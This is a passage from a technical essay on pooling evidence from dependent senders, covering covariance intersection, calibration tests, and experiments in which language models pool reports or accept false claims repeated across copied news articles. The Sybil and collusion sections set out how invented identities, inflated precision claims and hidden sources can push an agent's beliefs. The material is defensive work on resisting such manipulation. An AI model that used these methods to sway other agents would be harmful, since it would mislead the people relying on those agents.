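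One objection to these rules is that they ignore real corroboration. Suppose an agent will close a floodgate only if it is 99% sure that a flood is coming, and its senders are each right 80% of the time. Four independent warnings would justify closing the gate, but under the logarithmic pool the agent stays at 80% even after a hundred. If the senders are in fact independent, the agent will leave the gate open despite having enough evidence to close it.

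Defenders of conservative pooling reply that its loss of accuracy is limited, while overconfidence can grow without limit. With covariance intersection, the mean squared error in the river example never exceeds 0.67, the figure for a single report. Under the independence rule, if all the reports are copies, the stated variance falls towards zero as their number grows, while the mean squared error rises towards 2, twice the error of ignoring every report. In a loop, overconfidence also keeps an agent from learning much from new readings. At a precision of 85, a new reading of precision 4 moves the agent's estimate only 4% of the way to the reading, compared with 36% at the correct precision of 7.

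However, the loss is bounded only in absolute terms. Covariance intersection's stated variance is ten times the correct variance for ten independent reports and a hundred times for a hundred. A bound on estimation error also does not limit the damage from failing to act.

The reply is most persuasive when agents pass beliefs around repeatedly, copying is easy, or acting on a false belief would do irreversible harm. The objection is stronger when each report arrives only once, the senders use different instruments and models, and waiting is dangerous. Under these latter conditions, the receiver usually knows enough to use the split rule, which keeps much of the benefit of corroboration.

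A receiver that can put a probability on the dependence doesn't have to plan for the worst case. Suppose the four river reports either come from separate gauges or are copies of one report. The independence rule has a lower expected squared error than covariance intersection if the probability of copying is below one third. At exactly one third, both have an expected squared error of 0.56. The receiver can reduce this to 0.50 by using the expected error variance of the average report, which is 1.

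Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues treat the unknown correlation as a random quantity, which could, for example, have a uniform distribution. The expected variance of the pooled estimate then depends on the range of that distribution. For two reports of variance 1, if every correlation from −1 to 1 is equally likely, the expected variance of their average is 0.5, the same as under independence. If only correlations from 0 to 1 are possible, it is 0.75. A receiver that expects shared sources should therefore not treat positive and negative correlations as equally likely.

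### Which rule to use

The last column gives the variance that each rule states for the four river reports, including the prior.

| What the receiver knows about the dependence | Suitable rule | Main risk | Stated variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known: the errors are independent | Add the precisions | An unnoticed shared error | 0.33 |
| Known: who shares an error, and its variance | Full covariance matrix or a hidden variable | A wrong variance for the shared error | 0.56 |
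| Partly known: the size of each report's independent error | Split covariance intersection | Copies, which have no independent error | 0.56 |
| Partly known: the correlation is at most 0.5 | Split covariance intersection, with half of each variance in the unknown part | A limit that is too low | 0.56 |
| Partly known: one chance in three of copies, otherwise separate gauges | Use the expected error variance | A wrong probability | 0.50 |
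| Partly known: bounds on the joint errors of overlapping groups | Overlapping covariance intersection | Bounds that are too low or leave out some errors | Depends on the bounds |
| Partly known: common information of unknown size | Inverse covariance intersection, for a single round of pooling | Reused estimates or overstated variances | 0.67 (lower than covariance intersection only in several dimensions) |
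| Partly known: common noise of unknown size | Covariance intersection | Ignoring real corroboration | 0.67 |
| Unknown | Covariance intersection, or a logarithmic pool for beliefs that are not Gaussian | Ignoring real corroboration | 0.67 |
| Unknown, with two states and two possible actions | The best single source | Ignoring real corroboration | Does not apply |

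## Limiting the influence of colluding and invented senders

The shared errors discussed so far have been accidental. A slipped gauge is as likely to read too high as too low, so a receiver can treat its error as having a mean of zero. But people who coordinate their reports, or send them under invented names, choose their shared error to push the receiver towards a particular belief or action.

Suppose five honest senders report a quantity with independent errors of variance 1. An attacker adds k invented senders, who claim the same variance and all report the true value plus 2. If the receiver has no prior opinion and uses the independence rule, its estimate is too high by 2k/(5 + k) on average, and it states a standard deviation of 1/√(5 + k).

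| Invented senders | Average error of the pooled estimate | Standard deviation the receiver states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 1.60 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.10 |

With 20 invented senders, the estimate is eight stated standard deviations from the truth. If the receiver recognises the 20 as one group and gives them the combined weight of one report, the figures return to those in the first row, and adding more invented names does not change them.

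The direction of the error matters most when the receiver acts many times. If the 20 reports were accidental copies of one honest report with an error variance of 1, the estimate would typically be off by 0.8 on any one day, but the average error over 100 days would shrink to about 0.08. The error the attacker causes would still average 1.6. A receiver that learned the outcomes could subtract a constant offset, but the attacker can vary the offset or save it for an important question.

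If the receiver believes what senders say about their own precision, an attacker can do as much damage with one name as with 20. A single sender that claims a variance of 0.05 gets the weight of 20 ordinary senders and moves the estimate by the same 1.6. Covariance intersection would give that sender all the weight, so its estimate would be off by the full 2. The receiver should therefore estimate each sender's precision itself, or cap the claimed precision at what the sender's instrument can achieve.

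A group of senders with a clean record may still collude later, as with the three garages that were honest about cheap repairs. Methods that look for dependence in past errors may detect such a group only after it has colluded.

A group with limited weight can still move an average by any amount. With a sixth of the weight, the attacker can shift the estimate by 2 by reporting the truth plus 12. If the receiver instead takes the median of five honest reports and one false one, even the most extreme lie shifts the estimate by only about 0.25 on average. However, when all six senders are honest, the median has a variance of 0.21, compared with 0.17 for the average. The median also gives no protection if the receiver counts all 20 invented names separately, because they form a majority and the attacker can set the median to any value.

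### Making identities costly

The most direct defence is to stop one party from appearing as many. Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that this is practically impossible in a large network unless a trusted authority vouches that each identity belongs to a different party. Without an authority, an agent can test newcomers itself or rely on agents it has already accepted.

The agent can test newcomers by asking each one to do something that uses a limited resource, such as solving a computational puzzle, storing a large block of unique data or replying within a short time. An attacker with more resources can still pass as more agents. If it has 20 times the computing power of the weakest agent that the test must admit, it can pass as 20 agents. A harder test would shut out the weakest honest agents. All newcomers must also take the test at the same time, because an attacker that takes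 the tests one after another can reuse the same computer for any number of names.

Vouching adds further weaknesses. Suppose an agent accepts any identity that five accepted identities vouch for. Five colluding agents can vouch for an unlimited number of invented identities, and so can a single attacker with the resources of six minimally capable agents. If 100 honest agents run their tests at different times, an attacker with minimal resources can also present a different name to each group of five and so get 20 identities accepted.

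Douceur concludes that a network without an authority would need nearly equal resources for all agents, simultaneous testing across the whole system, and more agents vouching for each newcomer than there are faulty agents. He considers none of this realistic at large scale, and he warns that many systems rely on an authority implicitly. For example, one storage system identified computers partly by their internet addresses, and a proposed privacy feature that let computers change addresses would have undermined that identification.

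These results matter most when outsiders can join. They are less discouraging for someone who runs all the agents, since that person is the authority and can issue each agent a cryptographic key.

Putting a price on identities can help even if it doesn't make inventing them impossible. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, study people who sell training data under several names to increase their total payment. They show that if every extra name costs something, adding another eventually stops being profitable. In the example above, the first invented sender moves the estimate by 0.33, but the 21st moves it by only 0.015. A modest price would therefore stop an attacker from inventing hundreds of senders, but probably not from inventing the first few, each of which moves the estimate more than later ones do.

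Neither keys nor prices affect collusion between real senders. An authority can certify that the three garages are three separate businesses, which is true.

### Reputation that starts from the receiver

Agents in a network often rate one another, and a receiver could give more weight to senders with high ratings. Cheng and Friedman showed in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (2005) that no symmetric reputation rule is safe from invented identities. Traupman explains that a rule is symmetric if relabelling the agents leaves their reputations unchanged. Scores then depend only on the pattern of ratings, and no agent has a special position.

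An attacker can exploit a symmetric rule by copying the whole network. The attacker invents a counterpart for every agent and has the counterparts rate one another exactly as the originals do. The network now has two identical halves, so the rule must give both the same scores. The counterpart of the most respected sender therefore scores as high as the original, although no honest agent has rated it.

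The alternative is for each receiver to calculate how much trust can flow from itself to a sender through agents it already trusts. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) credits Cheng and Friedman with showing that certain asymmetric rules of this kind are Sybil-proof. One way to calculate such trust is to give each link a limited capacity and find the largest flow from the receiver to the sender. Ratings that invented agents give one another do not increase the capacity of the links that lead to them from the honest part of the network.

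The receiver must calculate the flow to all senders together. Suppose the five honest senders get one unit of flow each, and only one link, with a capacity of 1, runs from the honest agents to the attacker's 20 names. In a joint calculation, the 20 names share that one unit, and the estimate is off by 0.33. If the receiver calculates the flow to each name separately, every name gets a full unit and the error goes back to 1.6. A rule can therefore prevent any single name from gaining reputation through invented allies and still let the names together outweigh the honest senders when the receiver pools the reports.

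This kind of reputation excludes honest newcomers until someone the receiver trusts links to them. It also depends on the judgment of the agents between the receiver and the sender, since an attacker that wins the trust of 20 honest agents can influence the receiver through each of them.

### Letting senders earn their influence

A receiver that eventually learns the outcomes can make influence depend on past contributions. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, summarise an algorithm they introduced in 2007, called the influence limiter. They designed it for websites that recommend films or articles, but its accounting would also work for agents' reports:

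1. When a sender reports, the receiver records how far the report moved its current prediction.
2. When the outcome is known, the receiver credits the sender if the move reduced the error, and debits the sender if the move increased it.
3. On the next question, the receiver scales down the sender's influence so that the most damage it could do is its accumulated credit plus a small starting allowance.

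Each identity's allowance is c/n, where n is the number of false identities the receiver wants to withstand and c is the total damage it will tolerate. No identity can do more net damage than its allowance, so n identities together cannot do more than c. This bound doesn't depend on how many senders are honest. Senders who want to maximize their influence do best by reporting honestly.

The drawback is that honest newcomers' early reports have almost no effect. Suppose c is 1, and a sender with full influence could do at most 1 unit of damage on a question. An honest sender with full influence would reduce the error by 0.1 on average, and one with partial influence would reduce it proportionally less. The honest sender's allowance then grows by 10% with each report. To protect against 1,000 false identities, the allowance has to start at 0.001, and the sender needs 73 reports to reach full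 influence. To protect against a million, the sender needs 145 reports.

In general, the amount of information the receiver discards from each honest sender grows with the logarithm of n/c. Resnick and Sami also proved that no other algorithm can do fundamentally better. For some time, the receiver can't distinguish an informed sender from one who guesses at random, so it must limit both. If an attacker can create unlimited identities, a robust receiver has to discard everything that honest senders report.

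The bound applies to net damage over all questions, so a group can give good reports on a hundred minor questions and use the influence it gains to make one lie count. That may be acceptable for film recommendations, but it is dangerous if the lie is about whether to close a floodgate. A designer could measure damage by the harm a wrong decision would do, so that good reports on minor questions give a group little influence over important ones. The algorithm also counts only a report's immediate effect on the prediction. Resnick and Sami leave open how to deal with a report meant to distort how the system handles later ones.

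Senders can also earn credit by copying other people's work. *The Copied Item Injection Attack* (Oostendorp and Sami) searched more than 20 million comments on the technology news site Slashdot for users who had reposted somebody else's highly rated comment as their own. After excluding quotations, repeated slogans and other innocent explanations, it found 735 probable cases. The copies had an average rating of 2.15, compared with 1.16 for all comments, and were rated 0.73 points higher than the copiers' other comments. On Slashdot, good ratings raise a user's standing, and new comments by users with high standing start with a higher score.

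The copiers' own comments were worse than those of the people they copied, averaging 1.38 compared with 1.70. Copying therefore made users' standing less informative about the quality of their work. Oostendorp and Sami point out that the influence limiter would not prevent this, because it would count a good copy as a contribution. Agents that reuse old reports on recurring questions could build up influence in the same way. To prevent this, a receiver would have to credit whoever supplied the information first.

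### Counting evidence instead of identities

Identities would matter less if an extra name added no weight. The receiver in the opening example gave 20 names the combined weight of one report. To do this in general, a receiver must group reports by the evidence behind them and assign weight to each group.

Burnat and Davidson show that paying or crediting each identity separately gives senders a reason to invent identities. They consider Shapley values, which the designers of the Gaia Network also suggest for dividing credit, though the network's trust models remain unfinished. Suppose A and B each own a dataset, and the two datasets are worth 1 together but nothing apart. Each owner's Shapley value is 1/2. If A splits its data between two names so that all three parts are needed, each name gets 1/3 and A collects 2/3. With 20 names, A would collect 20/21, or about 95%. Burnat and Davidson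 prove that no payment rule can both give every reported identity its exact Shapley value and always make false names unprofitable.

A different formula, the Banzhaf value, removes the gain from splitting in this example. It gives each party its average contribution when every other party is equally likely to be present or absent. If A splits into two names, its total stays at 1/2, and if it splits into three, its total falls to 3/8. But three separate owners of those parts would collect more by posing as one.

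Burnat and Davidson propose calculating credit for clusters of evidence. Their method links items that appear to be the same or to have a common origin, treats each connected set as one cluster, and replaces the cluster with a representative so that copies cannot add weight. In artificial classification tasks, sellers who submitted duplicates or near-duplicates under several names earned 1.74 times their honest payment under ordinary Shapley values, but 0.96 times their honest payment when credit was calculated for clusters.

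The result depends on finding the copies. If the receiver in the opening example recognises 18 of the 20 invented senders as a group but counts the other two separately, the estimate is off by 0.75 instead of 0.33. Similarity also cannot reveal a seller who splits a dataset between several names without duplicating anything. Burnat and Davidson say the receiver needs other evidence for that, such as links between accounts, similar behaviour or identity checks. When they tested images and news text, changing the similarity threshold had opposite effects in the two domains because the similarity scores had different scales. A threshold tuned for one kind of report may therefore fail for another.

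Clone-robust weighting avoids choosing a single threshold. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, proposed a way to make similar items share their weight, for example similar test questions in a benchmark. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, extended the idea to any measure of distance, with social media posts as their main example. One version of their method works as follows:

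1. Choose a distance r and link all posts that are at most r apart.
2. Put posts in the same class if they are linked to each other and to exactly the same other posts.
3. Give every class the same total weight, and divide it equally within the class.
4. Repeat this for all distances from zero up to a limit, and average the weights.

Exact copies are always in the same class, and near-copies are for most values of r. Every post keeps some weight, so an attacker can't silence a post by duplicating it. Adding copies mainly affects the weights of nearby posts. Berriaud and colleagues prove an upper bound on a campaign's total weight that does not depend on how many posts the campaign adds. The program compares all pairs of posts, so the computation grows at least with the square of the number of posts.

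The bound weakens quickly if the copies differ from one another. When all distances up to the limit get equal emphasis, one term in the bound is 2n²s, where n is the number of original posts and s is the copies' spread as a fraction of the limit. With 100 original posts, s has to be below 1/200,000 to keep this term under 0.1. The campaign's actual weight may be far lower than the bound, but the guarantee is useful mainly for nearly exact copies or small collections.

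Berriaud and colleagues aimed to control the visibility of posts, which is a different problem from finding the truth. In a news feed, it may be reasonable for a hundred similar opinions to share the space given to one. But a receiver that measures distance between reported values penalises accurate senders, because their reports lie close together. Suppose the five honest senders have very accurate, separate gauges and agree to within 0.1, while the 20 invented senders all report the truth plus 2. With a distance limit of 0.5, the honest reports fall into one class for most values of r. The attacker then gets between 43% and 50% of the weight, and the estimate is off by roughly 0.9 to 1. If the honest senders had been less accurate and their reports more scattered, the attacker's share would have been closer to a sixth.

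The method does not specify how to measure the distance between senders. A receiver that wants to know the truth should therefore base it on their sources, models or account behavior rather than on their answers.

### Why senders would hide a common source

Once the receiver gives less weight to reports with a common source, senders who want influence have a reason to hide that source. For example, the four gauge readers should each get a weight of 0.2. If one of them leaves the gauge out of its provenance record, the receiver treats it as independent and gives it 0.5. Only the other three now seem to share the gauge, so they get 0.25 each. The four weights then total 1.25 instead of 0.8. In this example, hiding the gauge never lowers a reader's weight, and it raises the weight if at least one other reader lists the gauge.

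A receiver that can't check outcomes may pay senders for matching one another, but this can reward collusion. Jurca and Faltings, in *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments*, explain that payments based on the correlation between different buyers' reports can make it rational to tell the truth, and they look for payments that also withstand collusion. Under the simplest such payment, a sender earns 1 whenever its yes/no report matches another sender's. Two honest, independent senders who are each right 80% of the time match on 68% of questions. Two senders who copy each other, or who have agreed always to say "yes", match every time and earn about 47% more.

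A receiver that rewards agreement and gives extra weight to independence therefore gives senders a reason to copy and to hide that they copied. Bara considers it an open problem to design a system in which nobody gains by misrepresenting a report's content or origin.

The receiver can weaken the incentive to hide shared sources by putting all reports without checkable provenance in one group with the weight of a single report, rather than treating their sources as separate. A gauge reader that hides its gauge then usually gains little. But an honest sender that can't document its source also falls into this group. If it is the only member and an attacker adds 20 invented senders, it keeps only 1/21 of a report's weight. The rule also gives attackers a reason to forge provenance records.

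### Proving where evidence came from

Digital signatures make forgery harder. Each gauge can sign its readings with a secret key, and agents can pass the signature along with their reports. A receiver that knows which keys belong to which gauges can then check that a reading came from a real gauge and hasn't been altered. The attacker can still invent 20 agents, but the receiver can reject readings from any gauges it invents. Someone has to decide which keys belong to real gauges, so this scheme still needs Douceur's trusted authority, though a register of a few dozen instruments may be easier to keep than one of every agent that might send a report.

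A signature shows that a source contributed to a report, but it does not rule out other sources, because an agent that used two gauges could leave one out. The signature also does not show that the listed gauge is accurate.

Some senders cannot reveal their sources. Bara gives the example of a journalist who wants to show that two reports come from different people without naming either. He suggests that senders could commit cryptographically to their lists of evidence roots, then prove that the lists overlap little or not at all while keeping the entries secret. This remains a proposal. The proof would cover only the sources that senders listed, so two senders who both left out a common source could still prove that their lists do not overlap. It would work best if an agent's software recorded every source automatically and the agent could not edit the record.

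### Honest senders who look like a conspiracy

Signs of coordination can have innocent explanations. Suppose five farmers along a river see the water rising and send flood warnings within a few minutes of one another. They know one another, use the same app and describe the flood in similar words. A program that looks for linked accounts, similar wording and similar timing may well treat their reports as coming from one person. Bara's experiment with template wording produced this kind of error. At one of the thresholds he tested, the program merged 62% of pairs of reports that were worded alike but came from different documents.

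If each farmer is right 80% of the time, merging the five warnings into one report lowers the estimated odds of a flood from 1,024:1 to 4:1. An agent that needs to be 99% sure would then leave the floodgate open, as it would under conservative pooling. Such mistakes are especially harmful to small groups that see something others can't, since no one else will report it.

The receiver can assign a probability to deception instead of choosing between the two. Suppose the warnings are either all honest and independent, or all from one party that would send them whether or not there was a flood. The table gives the resulting probability of a flood, starting from even odds.

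| Chance that the warnings are invented | After 5 warnings | After 10 warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 99.9999% |
| 1% | 97% | 92% |
| 10% | 80% | 66% |

A 10% chance of deception reduces five warnings to the value of one. To be 99% confident after five warnings, the receiver must put the chance of deception below about 0.3%. In the lower rows, ten unanimous warnings are weaker evidence than five, because ten honest senders who are each right 80% of the time would rarely all agree.

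The farmers therefore can't strengthen their case by finding more neighbours to send the same warning. But if the receiver starts with a 10% suspicion, one more warning from a sender that it knows to be separate and honest, and that is right 80% of the time, raises the probability of a flood from 80% to 94%.

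## Testing whether a pooled belief is overconfident

Every pooling rule depends on what the builder believes about the senders, such as which of them share a source and how large their shared error is. If those beliefs are wrong, the receiver's stated variance is wrong too, and the receiver can't detect this from its own calculations. The builder can check by giving the system questions with known answers and comparing the receiver's errors with its stated variance.

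### How often the stated intervals contain the truth

The simplest test is coverage, the share of stated intervals that contain the true value. If a receiver's Gaussian beliefs are well calibrated, the true river level lies within 1.96 stated standard deviations of the receiver's estimate 95% of the time.

Bara ran this test in a simulation with the same variances as the river example, where the prior, the shared error and each private error have a variance of 1. The coverage figures below are for the independence rule and come from 60,000 simulated cases per row. The other two columns are calculated from the river formulas.

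| Reports from one source | Coverage of 95% intervals | Actual error divided by stated standard deviation | Average squared error divided by stated variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 83% | 1.41 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 69% | 1.95 | 3.8 |
| 16 | 52% | 2.77 | 7.7 |
| 32 | 38% | 3.95 | 15.6 |

With the correct covariance matrix, coverage stayed at 95% in every row.

A receiver that ignores every report and always states its prior also has 95% coverage, so good coverage doesn't prove that a receiver pools well. The builder should also check the log score, here the negative logarithm of the probability density that a belief gives to the true value, so lower is better. With 32 reports, the correct method averages 1.08, the prior alone 1.42 and the independence rule 7.27.

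A belief about a yes/no state has no interval to check, so the builder can group the answers by stated probability and check how often each group is right. If a sender is right 80% of the time, a receiver that starts from even odds and treats four copies of one report as independent will be 99.6% confident but right only 80% of the time.

### Comparing errors with the stated uncertainty

The ratio in the table's third column shows how far outside the interval the truth was, which coverage does not. It is the root mean squared error divided by the stated standard deviation, so it is 1 for a calibrated receiver and higher for an overconfident one.

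Engineers who track moving objects use a version that works in several dimensions, the normalised estimation error squared. If e is the vector of errors and P the stated covariance matrix, it is

ε = eᵀP⁻¹e

For a single quantity, the normalized estimation error squared, ε, is the squared error divided by the stated variance. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) shows that if the stated covariance is correct, ε follows a chi-squared distribution whose mean is the number of dimensions. The root mean squared error can't reveal overconfidence because it doesn't include the estimator's stated uncertainty, as *An EKF-SLAM algorithm with consistency properties* (2015) points out.

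*Recursive Distributed Collaborative Aided Inertial Navigation* (2024) averages ε over many simulated runs because a single run gives little information. *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* (2025) describes the check as a two-sided test, in which an average that is too high means overconfidence and one that is too low means excessive caution. For a single quantity and 50 independent questions, the average should fall between 0.65 and 1.43 in 95% of tests. With 200 runs, the number used in *Harmonic Mean Density Fusion in Distributed Tracking* (2024), the range narrows to 0.81 to 1.21.

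The squared-error test needs fewer questions than a coverage check. With 50 questions, it would detect that the independence rule is overconfident with four gauge readers about 94% of the time. Counting how often the truth falls outside the interval would detect this about 75% of the time, with a similar or lower rate of false alarms. The squared-error test is also more sensitive to a few very large errors, so a receiver can fail it even when its coverage looks acceptable.

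*5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026) reports that a simulated drone tracker was overconfident. The test statistic averaged 23.29 when it should have averaged 4, so the stated covariance was about six times too small. Changing the assumed measurement noise could not fix this, because the causes included a correlation between axes that the tracker did not model.

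The average can also hide overconfidence in one direction. If the two robots in the earlier example each supply one coordinate and their errors are perfectly correlated, the error variance is 2 along one diagonal and 0 along the other, while the receiver states a variance of 1 for both. The average of ε is then 2, the correct value for two dimensions. *Matrix-Valued Measures and Wishart Statistics for Target Tracking Applications* (2024) avoids this problem by averaging a matrix of normalised errors and testing its largest eigenvalue, which measures overconfidence in the worst direction. In this example, the largest eigenvalue would be 2 when it should be 1. In a simulation with two agents that exchanged tracks of one target, covariance intersection passed this test but was rather pessimistic.

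All these tests need the true state. A related test, the normalised innovation squared, only checks how well the receiver predicts its next observation, so a builder can run it on a live system. But it can give the wrong answer when senders share an error. For example, the receiver that pooled 32 reports from the slipped gauge as if they were independent predicts the next report from that gauge with a variance of 2.06, but the actual variance of its prediction error is 1.03. The test gives an average of 0.5, which suggests the receiver is too cautious, although its error variance for the river is nearly 16 times what it states. If the next report came from a separate gauge, the average would be 1.4, which would correctly suggest overconfidence but understate its size.

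### Adding a copy on purpose

A builder can test for double counting without knowing any true answers:

1. Pool a set of reports and record the mean and variance.
2. Add an exact copy of one report under a new sender's name, and pool again.
3. Replace the copy with a reworded version, and then with the receiver's own earlier belief as repeated by a peer.
4. Replace it with a new report from an independent source.

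The belief should stay the same in steps 2 and 3 and change in step 4. Step 4 is needed because a receiver that ignores every additional report would pass the other steps.

With four river reports that average 1.8, the independence rule gives an estimate of 1.20 with a variance of 0.33. Adding a copy of a report of 1.8 moves the estimate to 1.29 and lowers the variance to 0.29, so the rule fails. The test should cover the mean as well as the variance. If a receiver uses covariance intersection with equal weights on reports of 1.0, 1.5, 2.1 and 2.6, adding a copy of the last one leaves the variance unchanged but moves the pooled mean from 1.80 to 1.96.

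Bara turns this requirement into a definition, calling a pooling rule resistant if the pooled belief stays the same whenever a new report adds no information about the hidden state beyond what the earlier reports gave. A receiver that sees only the reports' contents can't tell a copy from an identical independent report. If the receiver passes step 2, the builder should therefore try step 4 with a new report that matches an old one. Passing both steps doesn't show that the receiver handles partial dependence correctly.

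### Plotting error against the number of reports

To measure partial dependence, the builder can collect many reports on each of a set of questions with known answers. For each question, the builder averages the first report alone, then the first two, the first four and so on, and plots the error variance of the average against the number of reports. If the errors are independent, the variance halves each time the number of reports doubles. In the river example, the variance starts at 2 and would fall to 1, 0.5 and 0.25 with separate gauges, but with the slipped gauge it falls to 1.5, 1.25 and 1.13, and levels off at 1.

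The level where the curve flattens is an estimate of the shared variance s, and the total drop is an estimate of the private variance v. A receiver needs both numbers for the covariance matrix or for split covariance intersection. The curve doesn't show where the shared error comes from, because a faulty source, a misreading that all the agents make and a constant bias would all flatten it.

### One document, up to 32 reports

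Bara applied these tests to a small language model that read short memos about invented companies. Each memo gave the revenue of one part of the business directly, a second part as a percentage of the first, and a third as growth over the previous quarter. The model had to work out the total. The companies' true revenues had a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, and the total implied by each memo differed from the true revenue by an error with a standard deviation of 50.

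The companies were invented, so the model couldn't have learned their revenues in training. Bara checked this by asking it to estimate revenue from each company's name alone. The model's errors were about five times as large as those from always guessing the average.

In the first experiment, the model read one memo about each of 300 companies, up to 32 times per memo. A program then pooled the estimates from these readings in three ways. The independence rule treated the estimates as separate evidence. The source-aware rule allowed for the memo error that the estimates shared but assumed that misreadings were independent. The third rule also allowed for correlated misreadings.

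| Rule | Coverage with 1 report | Coverage with 32 reports | Error divided by stated standard deviation, 32 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 94.0% | 26.3% | 5.47 |
| Source-aware | 94.0% | Never below 85% for any number of reports | Below 1.46 |
| Source-aware, with correlated misreadings | 94–95% | 94–95% | 0.95–0.96 |

The error plot showed what was wrong with the source-aware rule. The error variance of the average fell only from 9,177 with one report to 7,510 with 32, whereas with independent misreadings it should have fallen from 7,627 to 2,678. Rereading the memo barely helped because of the 0.72 correlation between misreadings. The river formulas suggest that with independent misreadings, the independence rule's coverage with 32 reports would have been about 45% instead of 26%, which is still badly overconfident.

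The third rule is less well established than the other two results. Bara decided to test it after seeing the source-aware rule fail on the evaluation data, and he describes it as exploratory. But he estimated its parameters from 100 other companies, so he did not tune them to the results they were meant to explain.

The second experiment kept the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos. With one memo, coverage was 40% under the independence rule and 86% under the source-aware rule. The gap narrowed as the number of memos rose, and with 16 memos both rules had 92.7% coverage. This shows that the overconfidence came from the shared source, not the number of reports.

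It also suggests that the model's misreadings were mostly specific to each memo. With 16 memos, the root mean squared error was 23.5, close to the roughly 21.5 expected from independent errors. The error would have been about 60 if misreadings of different memos had been as strongly correlated as misreadings of the same one. The earlier table of four agents gives a total precision of 0.78 for two gauges and one model, on the assumption that the model misreads both gauges in the same way. If misreadings are specific to each gauge, the total is 1.08, the same as with a different model for each gauge.

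These results come from one small model and one kind of artificial memo. Bara tried a larger model but could not use it to study repeated misreadings, because it had no setting for the randomness of its answers. He also did not test reports passed through a chain of agents.

### When counting each source once makes a model worse

In Bara's experiments, the language model only supplied the reports and a formula pooled them. Shao and colleagues asked language models to do the pooling, using the yes/no setup described earlier, in which two sources each produce three reports that are right 65% of the time. The prompt gave the prior, which reports shared a source, and the probabilities of error, so the models had everything they needed to calculate the exact answer. Four models answered 2,976 such questions, with and without an instruction to use only each source's earliest report and count it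 once. The score was the mean squared difference between the model's probability and the exact one.

Two of the models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, were almost perfect without the instruction to count each source once. With it, they followed the rule on every question, and their error on independent reports rose from practically zero to 0.044 because the rule discards good evidence. For example, starting from even odds, six independent "yes" reports should raise the probability to 97.6%. A model that counts each source once uses only two of the reports and answers 77.5%.

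Claude Haiku 5.5 started from a worse position because it gave too much weight to sources whose reports agreed. The table shows its errors.

| Dependence between reports from one source | Error of the rule itself | Haiku without the instruction | Haiku with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0441 | 0.0139 | 0.0434 |
| 0.3 | 0.0230 | 0.0185 | 0.0251 |
| 0.6 | 0.0123 | 0.0221 | 0.0126 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.0312 | 0.0010 |

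A model that follows the instruction ends up with roughly the rule's error, so its accuracy improves only if it was pooling worse than the rule before. Haiku lost accuracy at the two lower levels of dependence and gained accuracy at the two higher ones, although it followed the rule about equally well at the lowest and highest levels.

The fourth model, GPT-6 Luna, improved despite mostly failing to follow the instruction. Without the instruction, Luna stayed too close to the prior, and its error was 0.079 when the reports were independent. The instruction reduced this error to 0.065, even though Luna gave the rule's answer on only one of the 415 independent-report questions where that answer differed from the prior. Whether a model follows an instruction is therefore a poor test of whether the instruction helps.

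A gentler note did almost no harm to any of the four models. It said that copied reports add nothing, that the value of other reports from the same source depends on how they arose, and that the model should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. The strict instruction still helped more than the gentler note when a model pooled badly enough, as Haiku did at high dependence.

Shao and colleagues also replaced one report with a new report from the same source, with an exact copy, or with a paraphrase. Opus and Sol changed their answers by the correct amount for the new report, and their answers to the copy and the paraphrase differed by at most 0.0006. Haiku changed its answers by 1.2 to 2.8 times the correct amount for the new report.

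The near-perfect scores depended on giving the models the numbers. In an exploratory follow-up, the prompt described the dependence only in words and left out the error probabilities. Opus matched the exact answer on 319 of 998 questions and Sol on 435, whereas both had matched it on all 998 with the numbers. No model could have calculated the exact answer from the reduced prompt, but receivers more often have to work without such numbers than with them.

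A builder who doesn't have exact answers can still measure whether an instruction helps by running the system with and without it on questions with known outcomes. The score for each run is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). The unavoidable uncertainty is the same in both runs, so on average it cancels out when the scores are compared.

### Copied news reports

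The error probabilities of real copies are seldom known. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 sampled English news articles had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample contained only about 28% of the collection and many copies would have fallen outside it.

They then asked four language models to judge 80 false claims about invented people. The models saw each claim alone, in one news report, or in several identical reports from different invented outlets. In some cases, the models also saw a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. The table gives the share of false claims each model accepted.

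| Model | 1 report | 3 copies | 10 copies | 3 copies with the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 44% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 0% |

In this copy-insertion test, a model that passes should have about the same figure in all four columns. Llama and phi4 clearly failed, and adding a note that the copies share one source made no significant difference. Neither Gemini model showed a statistically significant increase from one report to three copies, but Gemini Pro overreacted to the note. Three copies should count as one report, yet it accepted 64% of the claims after a single report and none after three copies with the note. It also rejected every true claim about invented people when the note was present, so it seems to have treated the note as a warning instead of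 using it to count sources.

Llama also relied on the wrong cue, the number of outlets. It accepted 71% of the false claims when three copies of a report came from three outlets and none when the same copies came from one outlet.

Removing the copies before the model saw them worked better than explaining them to it. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into a stream of 15,084 real articles and showed each model only one report from each group of detected copies. Phi4's acceptance of copied false claims fell from around 60% to 9%, and Llama's to 7%. But Phi4 also accepted 2.4 percentage points fewer true claims, and Llama 10 points fewer.

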